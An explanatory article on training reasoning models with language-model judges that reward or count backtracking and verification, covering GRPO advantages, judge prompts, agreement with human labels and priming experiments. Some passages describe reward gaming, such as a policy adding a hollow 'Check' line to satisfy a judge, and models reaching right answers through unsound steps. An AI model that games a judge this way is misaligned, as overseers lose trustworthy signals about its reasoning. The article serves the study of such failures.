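# Rewarding backtracking and verification with a language-model judge, and how such rewards are gamed

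## What is a judge asked to reward in a reasoning trace?

A language model can be trained to reason by using a second language model as a judge to reward backtracking and verification. The first model writes out its reasoning on a problem, and the judge looks for habits such as checking a result or giving up on a failing approach. Training then reinforces the attempts in which the judge finds these habits. Most of the early research used the second model only to count the habits and based the reward on correct answers alone.

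The reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. The policy is the model in training. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem. The policy chooses its words partly at random, so it can produce many different rollouts for the same problem. The judge is a language model that follows a prompt, a set of written instructions, to label or score another model's output.

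A well-known trace comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models. An intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides, rearranged, and arrived at an awkward fourth-degree polynomial. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and said it would re-evaluate the problem step by step. DeepSeek presented this as an "aha moment", but in the part of the trace that the report prints, the second attempt also begins by squaring both sides. A judge has to decide thousands of times in a training run whether a model changed its approach or only said it would.

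### Five behaviours in one puzzle

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, to hit a target. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, the Stanford experiments from which much of this vocabulary comes, give the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, the target 32, and the solution (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Suppose the rules require each number exactly once. An invented trace might then run like this, with the name of the behaviour after each line that shows one:

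> Start with the 25 and add the small numbers: 25 + 3 + 4 = 32.
>
> Check: the total is right, but the 30 is missing, so this breaks the rules. (*verification*)
>
> Plain addition won't work. Drop it and try something else. (*backtracking*)
>
> The target is 32, and 32 = 8 × 4, so multiplying by 4 could be the last step if the other numbers make 8. (*backward chaining*)
>
> So first, make 8 out of 25, 30 and 3. (*subgoal setting*)
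>
> Options: 25 + 3 − 30 = −2. Then 30 − 25 − 3 = 2. Then 30 − 25 + 3 = 8. (*enumeration*)
>
> Check: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 8 × 4 = 32, and each number appears once. (*verification*)

Verification means checking a result against all the problem's conditions. In the example, 25 + 3 + 4 does equal 32, so checking only the total would have missed that it breaks another condition. Backtracking means explicitly abandoning a line of reasoning and trying another. The failed check in the second line is verification, and backtracking begins only when the trace abandons addition. The check in the last line succeeds and leads to no change of approach.

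Backward chaining means reasoning from the desired result back to what would produce it, here from 32 to 8 × 4. Subgoal setting means naming an intermediate target before working towards it. The two appear together in this trace, but a subgoal can also be set while reasoning forward from the start. For example, a judge's prompt from Gandhi and colleagues includes a plan to isolate *x* in one equation and then substitute it into another. Enumeration means going through several cases or candidates in turn. When the trace moves from −2 to the next option, it drops a candidate but keeps the same approach, so a judge could reasonably label the step as either enumeration or backtracking.

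Papers use different lists of behaviours. Gandhi and colleagues studied the first four but not enumeration. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) added enumeration and left out backward chaining. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) has six behaviours, including summarising progress so far, and *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) sorts reasoning steps into eight categories. Papers also differ in how strictly they define a behaviour. *Critique-GRPO* gives "Step 1... Step 2..." as an example of subgoal setting, so nearly any orderly solution would qualify. By contrast, the judge prompt in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) counts backtracking only when the model realises a path will fail and explicitly goes back to try a different one.

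All these definitions concern what is written in the trace. Gandhi and colleagues noticed that one of their models, late in training, stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried combinations until it found the right one. The model was presumably still comparing each result with the target, but it no longer wrote the comparison down, so a judge could not label it.

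### How a reward changes the policy

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own attempts and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Zeng and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gandhi and colleagues used the same scores and added 0.1 for correct formatting.

A process reward depends on the reasoning trace or its steps. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, tried both a single reward at the end of the whole output and a reward at the end of every reasoning step. The step scores came from a process reward model, which researchers train to score individual steps, whereas a judge works from its prompt. A judge's verdict that a trace contains verification becomes a process reward when someone uses it as a reward in training, even if the judge gives only one score for the entire trace. Without that use,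 the verdict is a measurement. Gandhi and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both had a judge label their models' traces, but neither group used the labels in the reward.

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced the algorithm behind most of this work, group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each problem the policy produces a group of *G* rollouts (16 in *DeepSeek-R1*). Each rollout *i* receives a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, and the algorithm turns the rewards into group-relative advantages:

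$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here *r̄* is the average reward in the group and *s<sub>r</sub>* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The numerator is the difference between a rollout's score and its group's average, and dividing by the standard deviation puts these differences on a common scale. The advantage is positive if the rollout scored above the group mean and negative if it scored below (*OR Else*, 2026). The algorithm then makes the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of those with a negative advantage less probable, within limits on how far a single update can go.

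Take four rollouts on the puzzle above, with correctness as the only reward:

| Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 25 + 3 + 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| (30 + 25 − 3) ÷ 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 30 + 4 − 3 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct rollout gets 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or roughly 1.73. If three of the four had been correct, each would have received only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A correct rollout therefore counts for more when fewer of the others are correct.

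The trace plays no part in this calculation, but the result affects every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. Standard GRPO with an outcome reward gives all tokens in a rollout the same advantage, so it reinforces or discourages right and wrong steps together. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often steps get the wrong signal. Another language model graded each step of a GRPO-trained model's responses to 500 problems from MATH, a competition-mathematics dataset, without knowing whether the final answer was right. It judged 6.6% of the steps in correct solutions to be wrong, though training reinforced them, and 51.5% of the steps in incorrect solutions to be right, though training discouraged them. If a rollout backtracks sensibly and then slips in its last line, training on it makes the policy, if anything, less likely to backtrack.

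### What a correct answer leaves out

Outcome rewards have a second weakness when every rollout in a group gets the same reward. Each reward then equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual convention of setting the advantage to zero, which leaves the policy with no reward signal from that group. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a benefit, because problems the policy always or never solves contribute nothing and learning concentrates on those at the edge of its ability.

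In the logs of a standard GRPO run with groups of eight, Yu and colleagues found identical rewards, and so no training signal, in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. *Reasoning Curriculum* (Pang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. This avoids updates on groups with no signal, but it cannot correct bad reasoning on problems where the policy always reaches the right answer.

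Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that an outcome reward can stop providing a training signal while the policy still has much to learn. Their model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and they could compute exactly how well its stated reasons matched the real ones. When they rewarded only the correct decision, almost every rollout got full reward from the start, and 137 of 150 training steps provided no signal. The score for the reasons went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the noise. Training on the reasons themselves raised that score to 0.871.

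A model can also reach the right answer through reasoning that does not support it. For example, crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to illustrate one of six kinds of unsound success they found in a model trained on outcome rewards.

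The main example is more troubling for anyone who plans to reward behaviours. The problem asks for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation for every positive integer. The model tries two pairs, and both fail. Under the heading "Try a different approach", it then writes down the correct pair with no derivation, tests it only for the number 1, and declares it a solution. Under "Verify the solution", it miscalculates and concludes, correctly, that no other pair works. This rollout receives the full outcome reward. The trace also has the wording of backtracking and verification, so a judge that looked for those behaviours might well reward it too.

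Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *FAPO* that such flawed successes make up 20% to 40% of the correct rollouts of three models. While they trained one model on outcome rewards, its accuracy rose steadily but the share of flawed successes stayed near 30%. I would treat these numbers as rough, because they come from a language-model judge, and several other judges the researchers tested were too quick to flag minor faults such as an unsimplified fraction. When the researchers penalised flawed successes, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better at competition problems, which suggests that flawed successes can help a weak policy learn.

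The final answer may not depend on the trace. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut traces off at successive points, made the model answer early, and measured how far its confidence in the answer differed from its confidence after the full trace. Outcome-only training improved accuracy, but on 19 of 40 tasks the written reasoning came to matter less to the answer. On many tasks the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to write. A verification step in such a trace could be well formed without affecting the answer.

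A process reward could in principle separate a sound solution from a lucky one, and rank rollouts whose answers are all right or all wrong. But within such a group, only the judge's score would distinguish the rollouts, so its mistakes would steer learning with no difference in correctness to counteract them. For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* used fixed rules to score answers and format. It avoided neural reward models, both outcome and process, because its developers had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

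Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the trained reward without improving what the designers meant it to measure. Arunkumar and colleagues use the term only for cases in which the true objective falls.

On the Countdown puzzle, a policy could game the judge with a single sentence. A policy that answers 25 + 3 + 4 might add "Check: 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, correct." The arithmetic is right and the sentence looks like a check, but the answer leaves out the 30, which the puzzle requires. If the judge accepts that line as verification, the reward encourages the policy to write more lines like it, whether or not they catch errors. It is therefore unclear whether rewarding a judge's verdict teaches the intended behaviour or whatever the judge accepts as that behaviour.

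## How does a judge find these behaviours, and how reliable are its labels?

A judge's prompt largely determines whether the judge accepts "Check: 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, correct" as verification. The prompt defines the behaviour and specifies what the judge must return, which may be a number, a yes or no, or a label for every step. Research groups have made different choices about both, and in most cases they used the judge to measure behaviour rather than reward it.

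### From trace to label

Several later groups adapted the procedure of Gandhi and colleagues, who sampled solutions of up to 1,024 tokens from the policy and gave each one to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model chosen as a compromise between cost and ability. The judge answered four separate questions about each trace, one per behaviour, each with examples. One example of verification in Countdown was "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22". The judge counted the distinct times each behaviour occurred, and the researchers averaged the counts over many traces. They also set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0. The same question about the same trace should then get the same count each time, though that count can still be wrong.

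*Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) studies how the instructions placed before each training problem shape a model's behaviour, and prints its own version of the four questions in full. Its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, receives the problem, the response and a description of one behaviour, and returns a count. The verification question covers both explicit checks such as "Since 25 is not equal to 22" and bare remarks such as "Too high!" and "This works!", so a two-word remark adds as much to the count as carefully substituting the answer back into the problem.

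Zeng and colleagues recorded only whether a response contained each behaviour, so a response that backtracks once counts the same as one that backtracks ten times. GPT-4o read the whole trace and listed the behaviours it found, each with an example from the text, and the researchers reported the share of responses that contained each one. They had dropped backward chaining from the list of behaviours to look for because they considered it irrelevant to their mathematics problems. They also gave the judge unusually strong encouragement to find good behaviours, instructing it to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors" and to look for good habits that were not on the list, such as creative analogies.

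For *Apriel-Reasoner*, researchers at the software company ServiceNow used a language model to split each trace into consecutive pieces, which had to reproduce the original text exactly when joined. GPT-5.4 then gave each piece one of eight labels. Four labels are the behaviours from Gandhi and colleagues, and the other four are setting up the problem, ordinary forward reasoning, stating the final answer, and "other", which means repetition or filler.

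Because each step gets only one label, the prompt needs rules for telling similar behaviours apart. A failed check and the change of direction after it get separate labels, as in the Countdown example. Subgoal setting applies only if the trace states the target before the work on it begins; a calculation that turns out to be useful later is forward reasoning. Finally, the judge reviews its labels and changes a step to "other" if an earlier step had already reached the same conclusion, even if the step looks like a check. This keeps repetition out of the verification total, but it also excludes a valid kind of check, solving the problem again by another method to see whether the answer is the same.

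In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained models in abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation from incomplete observations. They used one judge for the training reward and another, Gemini 3 Flash, to examine the resulting traces. To count backtracking, Gemini lists each event with a short quotation from the trace and a reason it qualifies, and the count is the length of the list. The prompt specifies what to include and exclude but gives no labelled sample trace. "Wait, that's wrong" counts, but a comparison of two valid paths does not, nor does a "however" that introduces a contrast without admitting an error. A program can check that each quotation appears in the trace, and a person can check whether it qualifies, but neither check would find events that the judge missed.

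### One trace, three scores

The invented Countdown trace in the previous section has seven steps. A judge that counts behaviours should find two verifications and one instance each of backtracking, backward chaining, subgoal setting and enumeration. A judge that records only whether each behaviour appears should answer yes for all five, so the second verification doesn't change its output. A judge that labels each step should mark two of the seven, or 29%, as verification. The ServiceNow list has no label for enumeration, so a judge using it would probably label the line that goes through the options as forward reasoning.

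A second trace on the same puzzle has twenty steps. Sixteen try one combination each, three interspersed among them compare a total with 32, and the last gives an answer.

| Score for verification | Seven-step trace | Twenty-step trace | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 2 | 3 | Twenty-step trace |
| Presence | yes | yes | Tie |
| Share of steps | 29% | 15% | Seven-step trace |

Even if the judge labeled every line correctly, the two traces would swap ranks depending on whether they were scored by the amount of checking or by its share of the trace. If training makes a model's traces longer, its verification count can rise while its verification share falls, so two papers could describe that model in opposite terms without either being wrong.

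### Judge labels against keywords

Some researchers use a cheaper method that needs no judge, searching the trace for words that tend to accompany second thoughts. Zeng and colleagues compared this method with labels from their judge, GPT-4o, while training DeepSeek-Math-7B with a reward for correct answers alone. Their keywords were "recheck", "rethink", "try again", "wait", "alternatively", "retry" and "however". The proportion of these words stayed low and nearly flat throughout, while GPT-4o identified substantially more of the behaviours as training went on.

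The researchers then read labelled traces to find out why, and concluded that many of the behaviours involve none of the keywords. In one trace the model writes "Let's check" and tests whether a number is prime, which is verification, but "check" is not on the list. Keywords also produce false positives. "However" is an ordinary word for a contrast, and the "Wait, wait. Wait." in the *DeepSeek-R1* trace preceded a second attempt that began the same way as the first.

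The review shows that this list of keywords was too narrow. It is much weaker evidence that the judge was right, because the researchers started from passages the judge had already labelled and didn't report how often they agreed with it. Two of their printed examples are doubtful. In the first, a solution finds the angle between two lines, and the researchers say it recalculates a dot product and two vector lengths, which they call "implicit verification". In the printed solution these quantities appear only once, on the way to the answer, so the ServiceNow rules would class them as forward reasoning. The second example is meant to show verification and backtracking without any keyword, but it contains "Let's try again", and "try again" is on the list. Some of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from the judge labelling behaviours that weren't there.

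### Agreement with human readers

Gandhi and colleagues write that their procedure identifies the behaviours reliably, but report no comparison with human labels. Salimi and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. They add that their measurements may be circular, because language models supplied both the training reward and the later scores.

The most useful figures come from *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which turns a trace into a graph. Each node is a sentence or part of a sentence, with a label such as planning, reasoning or reflection. Labelled links connect a node to the earlier ones it depends on. A "verify" link runs from a result to the step meant to check it, and a "backtrack" link runs from one plan to the plan that replaces it.

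Four members of the team labelled 31 traces by hand, two working independently on each. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.885 for nodes and 0.919 for links. So people can apply such categories consistently, at least if they helped design them and start from the same division into steps.

Language models did less well against these human labels. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the human labels that the model finds. The best model reached 0.865 for nodes but only 0.646 for links. If the two shares were equal for links, about a third of the model's links would be wrong, and it would have missed about a third of the links people drew.

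The figure for links is the relevant one because it includes verification and backtracking, but it covers all fourteen kinds of link, and either behaviour alone might score better or worse. The task is also harder than the one most judges face, because the model has to identify which earlier step a check refers to, while a judge that records presence only has to notice that a check exists somewhere. I would not read 0.646 as the accuracy of the simpler judges, but it is a reason to measure their accuracy.

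Measured agreement also depends on how people check the labels. Lee and colleagues also took 30 traces labelled by models, corrected the labels by hand, and compared the two versions. This time F1 was 0.909 for nodes and 0.869 for links. The different traces may explain part of the improvement, but people editing a model's labels are also likely to keep plausible ones that they would not have chosen themselves.

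Disagreements between human annotators were mostly predictable. For example, one annotator labelled "Given that Z is the midpoint, we can use the midpoint formula to find" a point's coordinates as reasoning, and another labelled it as planning. A judge that looks for subgoal setting has the same difficulty, because it must decide whether a sentence states a subgoal or is already part of the work towards it.

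### Wording and length

Small differences in a prompt can change what counts as a behaviour. Salimi and colleagues count "Hold on, let me re-read the problem" as backtracking. The ServiceNow prompt requires the trace to acknowledge a failure and then change course, so that sentence alone would not be enough. A prompt's examples can also be a poor match for the problems being judged. The published prompts of Taveekitworachai and colleagues illustrate the behaviours with Countdown-style number puzzles, but their judge applied them to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

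More seriously, their appendix prints the prompts for subgoal setting and backward chaining under each other's titles. This may be only a layout error. But they report 1,707 instances of backward chaining and 9 of subgoal setting for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B model, and describe backward chaining as the most prominent behaviour in all their models. It would be odd for a model to reason backwards from the answer so often and almost never name an intermediate step. In the ServiceNow labels, backward chaining rounds to 0% of the original model's steps. If the prompts were also swapped when the judge ran, the finding is about subgoals. The output would not have revealed the mistake, because a judge returns a plausible-looking number with either prompt.

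Direct tests of how trace length affects the labels are scarce, but there are good reasons to expect an effect. Lee and colleagues found an average of 29.2 nodes per trace when Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary chat model, argued about debating topics, and 455.6 when the reasoning model QwQ-32B worked on competition mathematics. Suppose that a judge looks at each node separately and wrongly sees backtracking in 1% of them. The chance of at least one false label in a trace of *n* nodes is

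$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which is about 25% for 29 nodes and 99% for 456. Even if no trace contained any backtracking, the judge would report it in about a quarter of the chat model's traces and in nearly all of the reasoning model's. Real judges do not make independent errors node by node, so the exact percentages mean little, but a long trace does offer more opportunities for a false positive.

A judge can also miss behaviours in long traces. The ServiceNow instructions for splitting up a trace tell the model not to stop at the first final answer, because traces often continue with checks and reconsideration of that answer. But they also let the model return only the opening part of a trace if the whole doesn't fit in one response. Any labels lost this way come from the end of the trace, which is likely to contain checks of the answer.

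### Categories drawn from the traces

All the lists so far began with researchers deciding what to look for. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose the categories instead. They gave Llama 3.3 70B traces from two models on the same question, identified the models only by neutral codenames such as "Omelet", and asked it to describe features that distinguished their reasoning. Llama then marked these features in other traces, and a simple statistical classifier used the marks to guess which model had written each trace. When the classifier guessed wrong, Llama read the misclassified pair and proposed more features. The process usually stopped after twenty rounds in a row without change.

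A researcher might not have thought of some of the resulting categories. For example, smaller models repeatedly re-evaluated the same information or kept switching between scientific theories. Two text-only models "visualised" molecules by writing out their structural formulas to examine the bonds.

In comparisons between large and small versions of the same model, these categories identified which model had produced a trace more accurately than the four behaviours of Gandhi and colleagues, by 11.7% on average. On the MATH-500 problems the four behaviours did about as well for all but the smallest models, so their disadvantage lay mainly outside standard mathematics. Recording how often each feature occurred, and not just whether it did, raised accuracy by a further 3% to 14%. High accuracy at this task does not prove that the traces contain what the labels describe, because a wrong label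 can still help to tell two models apart if it is wrong more often for one of them.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues also doubted that one list of behaviours suits every model. They had trained models to plan, write code or recall relevant knowledge before answering, and suspected that the four standard behaviours missed much of what these models did. They added five yes-or-no questions about the habits they had tried to teach.

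The graphs of Lee and colleagues divide verification more finely, into local checks, which happen in the middle of the reasoning, and global checks, which begin after the model has a complete answer. Local checks were about three times as common, at 19.1 per trace against 6.1. The scheme also has a "support" link for a result that the model derives independently and that agrees with an earlier one. A judge using the ServiceNow prompt would label the same step "other", which counts as unproductive.

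### What the labels leave out

A presence score stops being informative once nearly every trace contains the behaviour. The models that Lee and colleagues studied averaged some 25 checks per trace, so almost any trace would count as containing verification, whether the model checked its work five times or fifty. Subgoal setting is especially likely to have this problem when it is loosely defined. Zeng and colleagues saw the share of responses with subgoal setting rise four- or fivefold in their two smallest Qwen models, so it must have started at 25% or less. The share changed relatively little in models that already reasoned step by step. If a model already sets a subgoal in nearly every response, its score has little room to rise even if its subgoals get much better.

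Step labels, by contrast, make subgoal setting look almost absent. In the ServiceNow analysis, it made up 0.5% of steps before training and 1.4% after. A yes/no label for the whole trace can make the same behaviour look universal, because a single subgoal is enough for a yes, even in a trace of 200 steps, where it is only 0.5% of the steps.

Changing the unit does not fix the other limitation, which is that a label shows only that the model wrote a check, not whether the check was correct or needed. Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most global checks ended by restating the original answer, whether or not it was right. A judge can correctly label such a passage as verification because it has the form of a check.

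The "Let's try again" example from Zeng and colleagues shows how much a correct label can leave out. The problem describes three consecutive multiples of 3 with average *a* and four consecutive multiples of 4 with average *a* + 27. The smallest and largest of the seven numbers average 42, and the task is to find *a*. The model correctly derives *a* = 27, but then lists the multiples of 4 as 16, 20, 24 and 28 instead of 48, 52, 56 and 60. When it checks the average of the smallest and largest numbers, it gets 23 and correctly observes that this is not 42.

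The check has correctly shown that something in the trace is wrong. The model then writes "Let's try again", but it does not go back to the faulty list. It picks 24 and 30 as the smallest and largest numbers, finds that their average is 27, notes that this equals *a*, and gives 27 as its answer. The average is still not 42. Zeng and colleagues present the trace as an example of backtracking that emerged in training, and the wording fits their definition. The final answer is correct, but the model never fixed the error that its check had exposed.

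## Do these behaviours improve a model's answers?

A failed correction like the one in the problem about averages would matter little if backtracking and verification usually improved answers. There is good evidence that models benefit from these habits, but most of it comes from experiments that rewarded correct answers, not the habits.

### Two small models on the same puzzle

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown. A base model has been trained only to predict text, and "3B" means about three billion adjustable parameters. Both models had the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, with four rollouts per puzzle and a reward for correct answers plus the small format bonus. The researchers used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that they found more stable.

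Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen began to write much longer responses and solve more puzzles. It finished at about 60%, and Llama at about 30%. Qwen verified and backtracked more often as its score rose, while Llama did little of either throughout.

Before any training on the puzzle, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B, a model over twenty times its size. Gandhi and colleagues argue that this initial advantage explains the gap, because reinforcement learning on correct answers can only strengthen behaviours, such as backtracking, that already occur in successful rollouts.

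But Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, including the data they learned from, so comparing them is not enough to show whether these behaviours improve a model's answers. The researchers therefore changed Llama's behaviours directly and trained it again.

### Teaching the habits first

The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to solve 1,200 Countdown games for each of five mixes of behaviours, using only the behaviours in that mix. The mixes were backtracking alone, backtracking with each of the other three behaviours, and all four together. For each mix, they fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of the solutions, which means training them to reproduce the text, and kept 200 for evaluation. They call this step priming, and followed it with reinforcement learning as before.

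A primed model might do better only because it has learned to write more before answering. To test this, the researchers primed models on empty traces, and on traces of placeholder tokens as long as those in the four-behaviour set. They also made a version of that set that kept the behaviours but had only wrong solutions.

A second experiment used general mathematical text instead of Countdown solutions. A larger Qwen model sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, into those that showed the behaviours and those that hardly showed them. It then rewrote both groups in the same format of question, thoughts and answer. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens, and Llama was pretrained further on one set or the other before reinforcement learning.

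| What Llama-3.2-3B learned from first | Countdown result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Empty traces, or filler of matched length | About 30–35% |
| Solutions with all four behaviours | Comparable to Qwen |
| Wrong solutions with all four behaviours | Same as with the mostly right ones |
| Web mathematics rich in the behaviours | Comparable to Qwen |
| Web mathematics with few of them | Limited improvement |

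Most surprisingly, Llama evidently learned a way of searching even from wrong solutions, and reinforcement learning could then improve that search. Priming could also do damage, as when Qwen learned from empty traces and then stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

The priming experiment doesn't show how training on ordinary solutions without backtracking would have affected the model, because every mix of behaviours included backtracking and the two controls contained no reasoning. The web-mathematics control comes closer to that comparison because it has the same format and amount of text, but pages whose writers check and revise their work may differ from other pages in other ways.

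When Llama started with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while backward chaining and subgoal setting declined. But when the priming data paired either of these last two with backtracking alone, the model kept using it. The reward depended only on answers and format, so no judge influenced these changes. A reward that gave equal credit to all four behaviours would have counteracted the shift towards backtracking and verification.

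These experiments are strong evidence that a model with the right habits learns more from outcome rewards, at least on a puzzle that calls for trial and error. They did not test whether rewarding the habits as well would help more.

### Other models and harder mathematics

Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems each, rewarding only correct answers. They tracked the behaviours on OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level problems, so it makes sense to compare accuracy on the same set:

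| Model | Change in behaviours | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking rose from near 0 to about 50% | 11.6% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Little change | 30.1% | 40.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Little change | 31.1% | 46.4% |

A rise in these behaviours is neither necessary for a large gain nor enough to produce one. Qwen-2.5-7B gained ten points with almost no change in its behaviours, while Llama gained two although its verification multiplied. Mistral-Small-24B does look like a model that improved because it learned to check its work. Both Qwen models had the behaviours from the start, which fits the account of Gandhi and colleagues. The Qwen models may also have become better at checking, which a score based only on whether a check is present would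 not reflect.

These runs don't isolate the behaviours as a cause of better answers, because the same updates that made Mistral verify more may also have improved its algebra. The same caution applies to *Apriel-Reasoner*, in which the combined share of verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining rose from about 11% to 17% of steps during reinforcement learning.

Pang and colleagues come closer to a causal test because they removed parts of their training. Their full recipe for Qwen3-4B starts with fine-tuning on 10,000 correct mathematics solutions by DeepSeek-R1, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics and then on six subjects together. The resulting model averaged 61.3 across the benchmarks. The average was 57.7 without the mathematics stage of reinforcement learning, and 55.1 when the fine-tuning was removed too. The corresponding averages for Llama-3.1-8B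 were 51.5, 47.0 and 41.9.

The full recipe also produced these behaviours most often overall, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. But omitting each stage removed mathematics practice as well as any habits the stage taught, so the averages cannot separate the effects of practice and habits.

On problems about tables, the Qwen model without the mathematics stage backtracked about as often as the fully trained one. But its scores on the three table benchmarks average 55.4, below both the full recipe (58.6) and the model that had neither early stage (56.3). Pang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning quickly teaches a model to imitate the surface of such reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on its own attempts then makes that reasoning useful. Subgoal setting appeared in nearly every response under all three recipes, so it did not predict which model would score higher.

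### How much backtracking is enough

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) include worked solutions without backtracking, a comparison missing from the priming experiment. They generated traces with a search program for Countdown and Sudoku, and with hand-written rules for ARC-1D, a puzzle about inferring how one row of coloured cells turns into another. A trace with two backtracks enters a wrong branch twice, returns each time to the last correct step, and then follows the correct path. The models first learned from traces with a fixed number of backtracks, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the format.

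| Puzzle and model | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-1D, Qwen2.5-3B | **90.1%** | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| ARC-1D, Llama3.2-3B | **91.5%** | 85.3% | 87.2% | 82.6% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9% | **69.7%** | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Countdown, Llama3.2-3B | 37.6% | **63.0%** | 48.2% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | **28.9%** | 0.0% |
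| Sudoku, Llama3.2-3B | 9.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% | **26.9%** |

The best number of backtracks was zero for ARC-1D, one for Countdown and five or more for Sudoku, and Qwen2.5-7B followed the same pattern. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracking. Three puzzles are weak evidence for such a rule, and the Sudoku results were erratic. Qwen2.5-3B solved 28.9% of the grids after training with five backtracks and none after training with one or ten, which looks more like failed training runs than a gradual effect of adding backtracks.

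The Countdown results are more regular. Qwen2.5-3B did worse with three backtracks per trace than with none. Length doesn't explain this, since the outputs averaged 745 tokens with three backtracks and 796 with one. Priming the same model on flawless traces that went straight to the answer also hurt, leaving it nine points below the 47.9% it reached with reinforcement learning alone. A model presumably learns little from such traces about what to do when its first idea fails.

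One backtrack was also best on Countdown for a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 47.6% with one backtrack, 35.2% with none and 29.3% with three. On the MATH dataset, one backtrack per solution raised a very small Qwen model's score from 20.8% to 25.7%. The MATH result is weaker evidence because a stronger model had rewritten the solutions to insert a mistake and a recovery, and it may have improved them in other ways.

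Cai and colleagues also found, as Gandhi and colleagues had, that traces with wrong answers were useful for priming on most of their puzzles. But when Cai's team paired each puzzle with another puzzle's trace, reinforcement learning stalled, even though every example still contained backtracking.

One model trained this way writes "Wait, this doesn't lead to the correct solution", returns to an earlier step and arrives at 933. It writes that this matches the problem, but then submits an unrelated expression that uses the number 36 twice. A judge could find both backtracking and verification in this response.

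### Checks that only confirm

The priming studies concern what a model can learn from traces with these behaviours. A trained model's own checks might still do little to improve its current answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined this in *First Try Matters*, using 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used a language model to find every point where a trace reaches a possible final answer, and counted everything after the first such point as reflection.

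More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

This method leaves out any checking before the first answer. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) counted these earlier checks too, by having GPT-5 classify each step. They got a similar result, with between 85% and 95% of checks only confirming what the model had already derived. Both groups also found that models reflect more on easier problems, so a reward for the number of checks would tend to be highest on the problems where checking is least needed.

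These percentages sound worse than they are, because even a perfect checker would confirm 80 of 100 first answers if 80 were right. The rate at which a model replaces wrong answers with right ones is more informative. Kang and colleagues measured this rate for models they had fine-tuned, and found that the next answer after a wrong one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. Training on more examples of successful correction did not improve the rate.

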